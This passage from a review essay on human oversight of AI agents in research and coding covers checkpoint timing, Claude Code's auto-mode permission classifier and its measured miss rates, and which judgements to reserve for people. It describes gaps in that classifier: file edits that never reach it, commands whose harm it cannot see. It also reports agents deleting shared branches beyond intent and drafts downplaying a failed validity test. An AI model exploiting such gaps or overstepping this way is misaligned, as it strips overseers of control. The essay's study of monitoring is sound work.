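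The log also cannot show how well people judged proposals at their gates, because it contains no proposal that a person rejected. The most valuable correction began when an auditor agent, rather than a person, found a flaw in the draft's main claim. The claim was that the shape of the crystal surface reverses the effect of formate, one of the molecules in the reaction, but the two results behind it also differed in how densely formate covered the surface. A person then approved moving computing time from a less important calculation to a controlled comparison, which overturned the claim.

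It is not always clear whether the system or a human solved a problem. Fei and colleagues write in one place that the system diagnosed the restarting job by itself, but elsewhere they describe a human diagnosis and list the fix among the human corrections. They also built the system, so an independent log would be stronger evidence.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in a project to design neural networks. People wrote the brief. When progress stalled, they told the agent to favour new structures over adjustments to existing settings, and they required it to read its whole research log at the start of each session. The agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results. The paper classes all the human interventions as strategic, although the instruction to read the log looks more like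 a repair.

### How many checkpoints count as few

The number of review stops in a workflow depends partly on how finely the designers divide the work. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an industrial pipeline for improving the models that rank advertisements. At the boundary of each of its five stages, an engineer can approve the work, request changes or end the session. The pipeline has fewer stops than CoPilot, even though it includes review at every stage.

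*NORA*, the agent for spatial data science, pauses for human review at nine points. Some are decisive because later work depends on them, such as the choice of an idea and the approval of the narrative report before the agents write the paper. Others, such as permission to download large files, control cost or access, so the number of checkpoints means little without the purpose of each. The designers included the checkpoints because they believe a person must be accountable for the origin of data, the risk of fabrication and spending on computing.

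### Early, late or throughout

If early choices matter most, a few minutes of a person's time should help more at the start of a task than later. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that write research reports. The agents could ask questions while planning, researching or writing. A model answered in the user's place, using a reference report that the agent could not see, and the score measured how closely the agent's report matched the reference. The table gives average scores on 30 tasks.

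| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| Planning only | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| Research only | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Writing only | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| All three stages | 78.39 | 63.23 |

Planning was the best single stage for asking questions with both models. With Llama, asking only at planning gave nine-tenths of the gain from asking at all three stages. With Gemini, it gave less than half, so a workflow with only an early checkpoint would have lost most of the benefit.

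More feedback helped here, whereas extra approvals did not help in AutoResearchClaw. This is probably because each answer gave the agent new information about what the user wanted, while most of the extra interventions in the every-stage mode were bare approvals. In the main test, with seven models and 100 tasks, feedback improved the report in 74.4% of cases but made it worse in 19.9%. Feng and colleagues also had two people answer the questions on ten tasks. Their answers raised the average score by 5.5 points, compared with 7.2 for the simulated user, so the simulation probably overstates the method's benefit a little.

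Evidence from live users mostly concerns the danger of waiting until the end to check. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. In one condition, they checked the work only when the agent had finished. In the other, they also checked at intermediate points, chosen by a formula to minimise the expected total time. The formula weighs the time spent on checks against the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the steps that followed. Intermediate checks reduced task time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The experiment did not test checking after every step, so it cannot show that a few checks are better than many. In an earlier study with eight people, one participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

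Timing matters in customer service too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that human workers achieved more in emotionally charged chats when they took over from the agent early. The paper attributes this to customers being less upset at that point, so workers thought the conversation was worth saving and kept trying. Research has no direct equivalent of an angry customer, but a reviewer who first sees a project when it is nearly finished may also be too late to do much.

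Experienced developers often ask for review at a few decisive points. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all at least weekly. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, the most common concern. Milestone reviews may suit developers' working habits without reducing those bugs much, and the survey did not measure their effect on bugs.

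### When the decisive point is not on the list

A workflow with few checkpoints depends heavily on each of them. In the example with three risky stages, good gates brought the chance of a surviving error down to 11%. If the reviewer at one of those gates catches nothing, that chance rises to 23%. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, criticizes how often designers cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies, what information they see or how anyone tracks their accuracy. According to the survey, a reviewer who sees only finished outputs cannot observe the internal failures that matter most. Such a gate can make an unchecked result look as if a person had verified it.

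Advocates can plausibly answer that fewer gates leave time to do each review properly, with the code, logs and intermediate tables at hand, but this does not help with faults at stages that nobody thought were decisive. The miscount in the Superfund study arose in a routine step that few people would call decisive. The agent showed no sign of doubt, so a system like SmartPause might well have let it continue. An expert who joins only to approve the design and the final claims would have to go back through the earlier tables to notice that the totals did not match.

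## The case for automated checks in place of most approvals

A workflow with few human checkpoints leaves long stretches in which nobody watches the agent. Advocates of automation propose that a program or a model judge check every action in those stretches, and that people review only exceptions and finished work. They argue that approval fatigue affects people but not model judges.

Supporters of automated checks also point out that the alternative is often no check at all. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules by June 2026 that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off altogether.

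### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that reviews proposed actions before they run. Anthropic's documentation and an engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describe the steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow or forbid particular commands or require a prompt for them. It suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the classifier.
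2. It lets through most actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it would block, it examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
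4. A safe action runs. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the person again. Auto mode resumes once the person approves an action.

The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, unless the user has clearly asked for them. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the local copies. To clear a block, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent would overwrite. The approval normally covers only that one action, which makes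 it narrower than the lasting approvals Ma and colleagues recommend.

Some categories have no such exception. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and hostile text on a web page cannot reach it directly. However, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier does not have the information to determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

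Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier rereads the conversation at every check to enforce these limits. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and drop the message that set a limit, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold.

### From preview to default

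Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for one business plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The company advised people to use it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. All users had access by 10 July. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the individual and small-team plans on 14 August, and for interactive sessions on every plan by November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

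OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies any action that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the closed environment in which Codex works. With this agent, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

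### How much the classifier misses

Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%, mainly because the tests differ. Anthropic used its employees' sessions and synthetic cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after Anthropic strengthened it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used requests that deliberately left the target or the scale of the risk unclear.

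| Test | Actions tested | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the employee wanted | 17% | – |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Apollo Research, before strengthening | Deliberately difficult cases | 12% | – |
| Apollo Research, after strengthening | Deliberately difficult cases | 7% | – |
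| Ji and colleagues | 253 actions on ambiguous requests | 81% | – |
| Ji and colleagues | The 160 of those that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The quick first answer alone would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones. The second look cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. The 17% represents only about nine of the 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

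At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with just 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. Those blocks could all have been mistakes, and the only way to tell is to check them individually.

Apollo's result is better evidence that the classifier has improved. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Apollo had shared some of the cases with Anthropic, so the 7% is slightly too low. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the stronger classifier caught about half of the cases the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. At those rates, a 12% miss rate would fall to about 8%. Apollo built its cases to find weaknesses, so these figures don't estimate the miss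 rate in ordinary use.

The figures from Ji and colleagues are much worse partly because more than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command was missing, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Most of the gap remains when only the actions the classifier reviewed are counted. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the unusual requests. Their test also predates the changes that followed Apollo's work.

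### Harm that the command does not show

A classifier may not be able to predict what a command will do from its text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. A settings file in the project determines whether the command deletes the build files or the source code.

Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so the figure shows a weakness in the design but does not measure Anthropic's own setup.

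The proposed alternative saves a copy of a closed environment's state, then runs each command there with no network access. An approving model receives a short report of what changed, and if it rejects the result, the system restores the saved copy. Inside Claude Code, with the same models, this method cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9% and false alarms on the twins from 3.9% to 2.0%. In a separate test, a model that only predicted the effects, instead of observing them, prevented at least as much harm but wrongly blocked 61.8% of the twins.

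This approach works for changes to local files. It can't take back an email or undo a change on someone else's server, so those actions still need a decision in advance.

### What stays with people

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on), because the classifier misses some dangerous actions. If a company's agents attempt ten such actions a month and the classifier misses 17% of them, one or two will get through. That may be tolerable when the damage is a lost afternoon of work, but not when it is a deleted customer database.

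Some customers in Anthropic's publicity keep human checks at similar points. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who checks each action by hand when a session touches production systems. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Otherwise, engineers mostly review finished work, such as the three proposed code changes from one overnight run at Nuro.

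### Letting a sample decide

Auto mode decides on individual actions. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, ask when an organisation may release finished answers without human review. They require a release policy to pass a test on expert-graded samples before it is used.

In their workflow, one model proposes an answer and a second scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first model can then revise its answer, for up to ten rounds. A policy sets the required score and the number of rounds allowed. It releases the first answer that reaches the score within that limit and sends every other task to an expert.

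Before the organisation uses a policy, experts grade a sample of answers that the policy would have released. Suppose they grade R answers and find B errors, and the organisation tolerates an error rate of α. The test calculates

p = P(Binomial(R, α) ≤ B)

The p-value, p, is the chance of seeing so few errors if the policy's true error rate were exactly α. A small p is evidence that the true error rate is below α. The organisation approves policies whose p is small enough and uses the approved policy that releases the most work. If no policy passes, experts handle everything.

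With no errors in the sample, p is (1 − α)^R. For a tolerance of 5%, 0.95^59 is about 0.049, so 59 is the fewest error-free cases that give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. A sample with one error needs 93 cases to give the same confidence.

An organisation that tests many policies on the same data needs a stricter standard, because one of them may pass by luck. Cho and Sun compare 30 policies and accept a 10% risk of approving one that is not good enough. Under their correction, 88 error-free answers are enough to approve a policy that allows all ten rounds.

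### Results on financial questions

Cho and Sun tried the method on questions about company financial reports. One question was how much a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales were highest. An agent that picks the wrong year will produce a neat but wrong percentage, much like the miscount in the Superfund study.

On 1,476 especially hard questions, the first attempt was right 33% of the time and the tenth 78%. Releasing first answers that scored at least 0.90 would have given an error rate of 13.5%. A much stricter policy, which required a perfect score within ten rounds, released answers to 18% of the questions, and only 1.5% of those answers were wrong.

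Even with 800 expert gradings, the method still did not approve the strict policy at a 5% tolerance in any of 30 repetitions. The gradings were spread over three score thresholds, and few answers reach a perfect score, so probably fewer than 100 of the 800 concerned this policy. With an error rate of 1.5%, a sample of 88 answers is free of errors only about a quarter of the time. At a 10% tolerance, the method approved the policy in 22 of the 30 repetitions. The workflow then released answers to an average of 10.6% of new questions without review, with no errors among them.

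Results were better across the full range of questions. At a 5% tolerance, the average share released rose from 2.5% with 1,000 gradings to 24.2% with 5,000, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. A simpler rule, which released an answer after several high scores in a row, handled 77% to 87% of questions but had error rates of 5.7% to 8.2%. When the rule required perfect scores in a row, it made no errors but released almost nothing.

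Five thousand gradings is a lot of work to avoid reviewing a quarter of later answers. If the gradings are extra work, the organisation has to process about 20,700 more questions before the reviews it avoids match the gradings it did. The extra work is much smaller if experts would have reviewed those answers anyway. The grades in this experiment came from the benchmark's answers and a corrected automatic grader, with a researcher settling unclear cases, rather than from a panel of experts. Experts who disagree with one another could make approval harder.

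An allowed error rate of 5% would also be far too high for dangerous actions. A team would need about 30,000 error-free database deletions to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is a mistake.

### Who gains from fewer interruptions

Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes, and Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. The company also ran or paid for most of the favourable tests, including a trial in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human approvers did. The independent tests by Ji and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues produced much less favourable results.

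Anthropic has, however, published figures that don't help its case, including a 17% miss rate that it called "the honest number". It also wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he wants more independent confirmation that it resists hostile instructions, and would rather limit what agents can reach.

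Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

All these comparisons are between auto mode and frequent prompts. They don't cover the arrangement that careful supporters of human approval recommend, in which a person sees a few well-prepared requests about irreversible actions. Users can also combine auto mode with human approval by writing rules that always require a prompt before particular commands.

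### When the sample goes out of date

Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only while both models and the mix of tasks stay the same. A harder mix alone can greatly increase the error rate. After ten rounds, 11% of answers overall were wrong, compared with 22% of answers to the hard questions.

Models also change quickly. Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate in March with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but its documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the default. Sonnet 5 may well be better, but the March measurement didn't include it.

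The obvious remedy is to keep grading a random sample of released work and to repeat the approval test after every major change, but this takes time. A team that grades ten released answers a week needs six weeks to grade 59, and by then it may have a new model. It could send more work to experts in the meantime, but that would reduce the savings. Human approvers need retesting too, since their past catch rate may not hold for a new agent with different faults.

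### Safe actions and good work

A check on actions cannot show whether the work is good, so auto mode would have let Seto's faulty grouping analysis through. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes an even narrower check, which covers only the agent's requests to cross a boundary.

Most advocates accept this and would check the output separately. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI researchers, proposes automated code review for this because agents soon write more code than people can read thoroughly. Auto mode worsens that problem if it leads to 25% more code changes and people still have to review each one.

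Cho and Sun's method measures quality because experts grade the answers. But it needs a long series of similar tasks, such as thousands of questions about financial reports. A research project like Seto's happens once, so there aren't 59 earlier cases to grade.

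## The case for reserving some judgements for people

Cho and Sun could measure error rates because each of their financial questions had a right answer. Nobody can grade the choice of a research question that way, because it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking. People who want to reserve some judgements for humans have decisions like this in mind, and they accept that agents can do much of the other work.

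### Zhang's framework

In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Yongjun Zhang (2026) sorts research tasks by how codifiable they are and how much tacit knowledge they need. A task is codifiable to the extent that someone can break it into explicit steps. A literature search is highly codifiable because an agent can query databases, apply inclusion criteria and extract themes. Tacit knowledge is what people use but cannot fully put into words, such as a sense of which debates in a field are still live.

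The two dimensions give four types of task.

| Type | Potential for automation | Tacit knowledge needed | Examples | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | High | Low | Running regressions, drawing charts, scanning data for sensitive information | The agent does it |
| Communication | Medium to high | Medium | Drafting prose, replying to reviewers, writing grant proposals | The agent drafts and the researcher judges |
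| Planning | Medium | High | Choosing a strategy for showing cause and effect, making ethical judgements | The agent offers options and the researcher chooses |
| Formulation | Low | Very high | Finding a new question, recognising that existing theory is inadequate | The agent assists and the researcher judges |

Zhang calls communication the "dangerous middle zone" because an agent's draft can look good but contain errors that only an expert would notice.

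| Task | Codifiable? | Tacit knowledge | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature synthesis | High | Low | Yes |
| Method selection and code | High | Medium | Yes, with oversight |
| Running the analysis | High | Low | Yes |
| Drafting prose | Medium | Medium | Partially |
| Formulating the research question | Low | High | The agent only assists |
| Creating theory | Low | Very high | No |
| Judging the state of the field | None | Extreme | Never |

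The tables differ on the choice of method. The first lists it under planning, which needs a lot of tacit knowledge, while the second lists it as a task to delegate with oversight. The difference matters in practice because study design is one of the points where advocates of a few decisive checkpoints most want an expert.

### A boundary inside every stage

Zhang argues that every stage of a project includes some work to delegate to agents and some to keep for people, so it is a mistake to give design to people and analysis to agents. During analysis, for example, an agent can write code that compares how two groups changed after a new policy. The comparison is valid only if the groups would have changed in the same way without the policy. The code does not establish whether that is true in a particular place, which requires judgement.

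This is a problem for checkpoints, which sit between stages. A reviewer at the end of the analysis sees a table of results and may not notice the judgement behind it. Zhang's own software, scholar-skill, a Claude Code plug-in with 26 sets of instructions, partly avoids the problem by offering the researcher options to choose from. It also has quality gates.

The software also does much of the work of formulating the research question. Before the researcher settles on a question, five agents rate the candidates, acting as a theorist, methodologist, domain expert, journal editor and devil's advocate. A researcher who simply takes the top-rated question has delegated the task that Zhang most wants to reserve for people.

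### What Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who distinguished in a 1962 article between what people attend to and what they rely on while doing so. A pianist attends to the music and relies on finger movements. Concentrating on the fingers usually makes the playing worse. People can describe what they attend to, but they are often unsure or unaware of what they rely on.

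Polanyi thought that research depends on this kind of knowledge. According to the introduction *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he believed that hunches and informed guesses guide exploration before anyone can state them formally. In a passage quoted in *more Meno*, he applies this to the choice of problem, writing that to see a problem is "to see something that is hidden", because the researcher senses that scattered facts belong together before knowing how.

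Polanyi used tacit knowledge to answer a paradox in Plato's *Meno*. Searching for a solution seems pointless, because someone who knows the solution doesn't need to search and someone who doesn't know it can't tell what to look for. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022), a reply to Polanyi, argues that the paradox can be answered without tacit knowledge. Factoring a large number shows how this could work, since anyone can test a candidate by division without knowing the factors in advance. An agent can search this way too. But there is no such test for whether a question is worth asking, so Polanyi's account is more convincing for choosing problems than for solving them.

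### Problem framing

Problem framing means deciding which question is worth asking. In Zhang's example, a study of residential segregation, an agent can produce a competent research agenda with sensible hypotheses. But it cannot determine whether leading scholars find the angle interesting or stale, whether a dispute over how to measure segregation will make the design politically fraught, or which kind of explanation a particular editor prefers. Researchers learn these things over years of conferences and rejected papers.

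Some of the knowledge people bring to choosing a research question is about what gets published, but an angle that bores specialists may still be the right one for a city deciding where to build housing. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) gives a better reason for human judgement: formal criteria cannot fully assess how much a question matters to patients, the field and society. For example, a researcher might use a dataset to study either whether a drug shortens hospital stays or whether it leaves patients too tired to work. If the two questions are equally new and feasible, the choice depends on whose problem matters more, and patients may have a better claim to make it than the agent or the researcher.

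Sometimes the best question is outside the existing literature. In 1973, the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued for "the strength of weak ties", the idea that acquaintances can be more useful than close friends because they connect people to other social circles. Zhang believes nobody could have derived this idea from earlier research on networks, but concedes that most published work does not need this kind of originality.

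### Theoretical interpretation

Theoretical interpretation involves working out what a result means and whether existing theory fits it. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent reproduce and extend a published study of simulated Higgs boson decays into four muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. Physicists use the muons' angles to calculate a number called I₃, which they use to test for correlations that only quantum physics allows. The agent's values were within about 2% of the published ones.

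Gao and colleagues then asked whether the simulated detector was distorting I₃ and, if so, why. They did not give the agent an answer to aim for. The agent went through 200,000 simulated events one processing stage at a time and found that a selection rule caused the largest part of the distortion. The rule discards muons with too much other activity around them, and it removed muons at some angles more often than at others. The agent traced these losses to particles from another decay in the same event and to radiation, some of it from the muons themselves.

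People approved the definitions before the full run, assessed whether the proposed tests made physical sense and chose the final claims. But the agent did much of the interpreting, including proposing rival explanations and rejecting poor ones. Gao and colleagues say the human role is meant to prevent changes to the analysis after the results are known and to keep researchers responsible for the interpretation. People were involved throughout this one case, so it cannot show how much their judgement improved the result. It also did not test whether an agent can recognise that a theory is wrong, because known physics explained the distortion.

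### Contextual reasoning

Contextual reasoning means working out what the local setting requires when nobody has written it down. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a test of the economics pipeline HLER, in a version with a third human gate for the strategy used to show cause and effect. In one run, the agents studied whether China's insurance scheme for urban employees leads older people to use more outpatient care. People who joined the scheme spent more on outpatient care, and the agents used machine learning to adjust for other differences.

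The adjustment did not account for how people came to enrol. Enrolment was closely tied to retirement, and poor health can lead people to retire, so the same illness could explain both the enrolment and the extra doctor's visits. Early drafts attributed the increase in visits to the insurance, while the final one described only an association and made much weaker policy claims. The system's own review process identified the problem, so agents can supply some context that nobody gives them. This problem was probably easy to find because economists have written a lot about health and retirement.

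Agents should do worse on subjects that less has been written about. In the same experiment, a version without human gates, in which agents also wrote the data-processing code, had critical failures in 88% of runs on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, compared with 64% to 72% on three modern datasets. This fits the prediction, but each figure comes from only 25 runs, and a gap between 64% and 88% would arise by chance about one time in ten. The failure rate on the Qing registers fell to 16% when human gates were added and fixed code replaced the agents' data-processing code. However, studies that the human investigator refused to approve counted as successes, so refusing every study would have produced a failure rate of zero.

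Missing context also causes trouble in mathematics. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that translates written mathematics into a form that a computer can check. The system relies on human review for special cases where the text implies a constraint without stating it. For example, a textbook chapter might deal only with finite graphs but not repeat this in every theorem. A translation that leaves out "finite" would state a different theorem, which might be false.

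### Experts for research value, models for proofs

*VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that develops theorems about machine learning. In the first part, agents survey the literature, choose directions, propose ideas and turn each promising idea into a precise statement to prove. A human expert can approve the result of each stage, edit it or ask for another attempt. In the second part, agents write the proof and other agents review it. Some check the outline, the fit between the parts and the individual steps. Four more examine the assembled proof for structural gaps, invalid derivations, misused citations and overlooked boundary cases.

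The designers divide the work this way because judging the value of a research direction is open-ended and depends heavily on expertise. Once the statement and its assumptions are fixed, a reviewer can compare the proof with explicit requirements. The experts are optional, though. In autopilot mode, the system approves the early stages by default.

VALG's boundary lies between stages, but questions of value come up again later. If a proof fails because the statement is at fault, the system proposes a related, possibly narrower version. Someone then has to decide whether the new version is still worth proving. This supports Yongjun Zhang's claim that judgement is needed in every stage.

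VALG attempted nine open subproblems from a 2026 conference on learning theory. Two runs produced theorems that matched the scope of the original question, and the other seven gave partial results. One of the two successful runs had to find a condition, comparable to a standard one for polynomials, that keeps a certain quantity finite. VALG found a condition that works, and a separate agent gave the result 10 out of 10 for progress. Under VALG's own division of labour, an expert would decide whether it is the kind of condition the people who posed the question wanted, because that is a judgement of research value.

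### What the problem-reductions project kept for people

In *Problem Reductions at Scale*, Pan, An and Liu (2026) used agents to build a library of reductions. A reduction translates one hard computing problem into another, so that software for the second can also solve the first. An airline could use one to put its crew schedule into a form a commercial optimiser accepts. In about three months, a small team and its agents produced 265 reductions among 190 types of problem.

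Each addition to the library goes through six stages. An expert proposes it in mathematical language, and a maintainer checks that it is useful and correct. One agent writes the code and others review it. A maintainer then decides whether to merge it, and goes over the result with the expert. The agents work alone only when writing the code and doing the first review.

Pan and colleagues list four responsibilities that they say must stay with people.

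| Responsibility | Their reason |
|---|---|
| Selecting which reductions to add | It requires knowing what the community needs, and people are the source of that information |
| Verifying that the algorithm is correct | It requires deep reasoning, and models get much worse as problems become more complex |
| Constructing standard examples | It is creative work, and people are the end users and the best judges |
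| Authorising merges | It is critical to security, so a person with long-term memory must be responsible |

The reason for verification has weakened quickly. Pan and colleagues wrote that AI still largely could not solve research-level mathematics, but AI systems have since proved major research results.

The standard examples, small problems that serve as both tests and illustrations in the manual, are harder to dismiss. Agents tend to choose toy cases that meet the formal requirements but lack the structure that makes the reduction difficult. Pan and colleagues found this structure hard to put into words, so they could only nudge the agents with proxies such as the number of variables. Experts can recognise a good example without being able to say exactly what makes it good, which is close to what Polanyi described.

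Pan and colleagues call themselves replaceable "plugins" because a new expert could take over any of these responsibilities.

### Three meanings of "cannot be delegated"

People who say that a task cannot be delegated may mean that agents do it badly. Yongjun Zhang's argument from tacit knowledge is of this kind, as are Pan and colleagues' reasons for keeping verification and standard examples. Researchers can test such claims, which stop being true if agents improve enough. Sometimes an agent does badly only because it lacks information. Even a better model must be told which reductions users need, so the remedy is for the agent to ask. Luo and Leon-Garcia list clarification of intent as a separate reason for human oversight, alongside contextual judgement and human authority.

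Another argument for reserving some judgements for people is that an agent may do a task well but nobody can check its work. *Research with AI Agents* warns that the records of complex agents' reasoning and tool calls are too long for people to review. VALG's designers say that AI-generated proofs often use too much notation and obscure the main argument, so they take experts a lot of effort to verify. Yongjun Zhang claims that people who never do a task cannot check it.

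When an agent's work is hard to check, giving the task to a person does not always help, because the person's work may be just as hard to check. For example, nobody can verify a professor's choice of research question in advance. Colleagues trust the choice because of the professor's record, and an agent could build up a record too. Where work is hard to check because the evidence is hard to read, agents can help. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which is about software engineering, recommends that agents turn raw logs into something people can read.

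The third meaning is that the decision belongs to someone by right or responsibility, however able the agent is. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) calls it unlikely that "my AI did it" will ever excuse botched research. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* proposes that people define which consequences of new software are acceptable. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, only a person can mark a theorem as verified after it fails the computer's check, for example because the source contains a misprint. Polanyi's philosophy also offers some support. A passage quoted in *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge* calls comprehension "a responsible act", which suggests that understanding involves a personal commitment.

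Better agents do not weaken this last argument, but it shows only who should have the final say. A researcher responsible for a paper can still let an agent choose the methods and interpret the results, if they understand the work well enough to vouch for it. The argument therefore supports human approval of the final claims more strongly than human work at every stage.

The main reason to reserve contextual reasoning for people is that agents do it badly, so the case could weaken quickly as agents improve. Problem framing is different when the choice of question affects other people, because they may have a right to a say in that choice however capable agents become.

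### Tacit or only unwritten

The framework is a conceptual argument based on one system, which Zhang built. Zhang acknowledges that no user study or controlled experiment has tested it and that the four types simplify a continuous range. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) points out that the framework covers only social science, but suggests that its two dimensions would be useful in other fields.

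Codifiability and the need for tacit knowledge may be a single dimension. In both of Zhang's tables, tasks that are harder to codify need more tacit knowledge, and no task is both highly codifiable and heavily dependent on tacit knowledge. This is not surprising, because a task is codifiable if people can put it into explicit rules, and tacit knowledge is knowledge they cannot put into words.

Some of Zhang's examples could also be written down but haven't been. An editor's preferences may not appear in print, but a colleague can explain them in a sentence. In another HLER run, the agents studied whether insurance for rural residents in China reduced inflammation, using urban residents for comparison. A statistical test showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the policy began, which made the comparison invalid. Early drafts played this down, and the human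 investigator eventually, and rightly, refused to approve the study. A written rule to stop when the test fails would have had the same effect.

Tsoukas (2002) argues that people cannot write down, capture or convert tacit knowledge and can only show it in what they do. If that is right, an editor's preferences are not tacit knowledge, and Zhang's argument covers fewer tasks than the tables suggest. It would still cover the choice of a good standard example.

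Agents may be able to learn even knowledge that people cannot put into words. Zhang argues that AI systems have access only to explicit knowledge, but language models learn from examples of what people write as well as from stated rules. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" instead of "a red big ball" without being able to explain why, and language models get the order right too. It is probably harder for models to learn judgements that leave little trace in text, such as an experienced researcher's reasons for dropping a project before anyone else heard about it.

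It is unclear what result would count against Zhang's claim about originality. In response to a study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated more novel than experts' ideas, Zhang says that the AI was recombining what already existed. That may be true, but almost any new idea combines older ones.

Teams can find out which of their unwritten judgements could be written down by asking reviewers to record why they reject work. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, auditor agents use the human reviewers' guidelines to make simple corrections, leaving the subtle cases to the experts. If reviewers agree on those cases but cannot write a guideline that predicts their decisions, they are probably using tacit knowledge.

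## How much human reviewers catch

Reserving a judgement for a person helps only if that person notices when the agent is wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. In the main experiments to date, people caught between 14% and 76% of the faults, though the experiments differed in what reviewers saw and how often faults occurred.

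### One dangerous command per session

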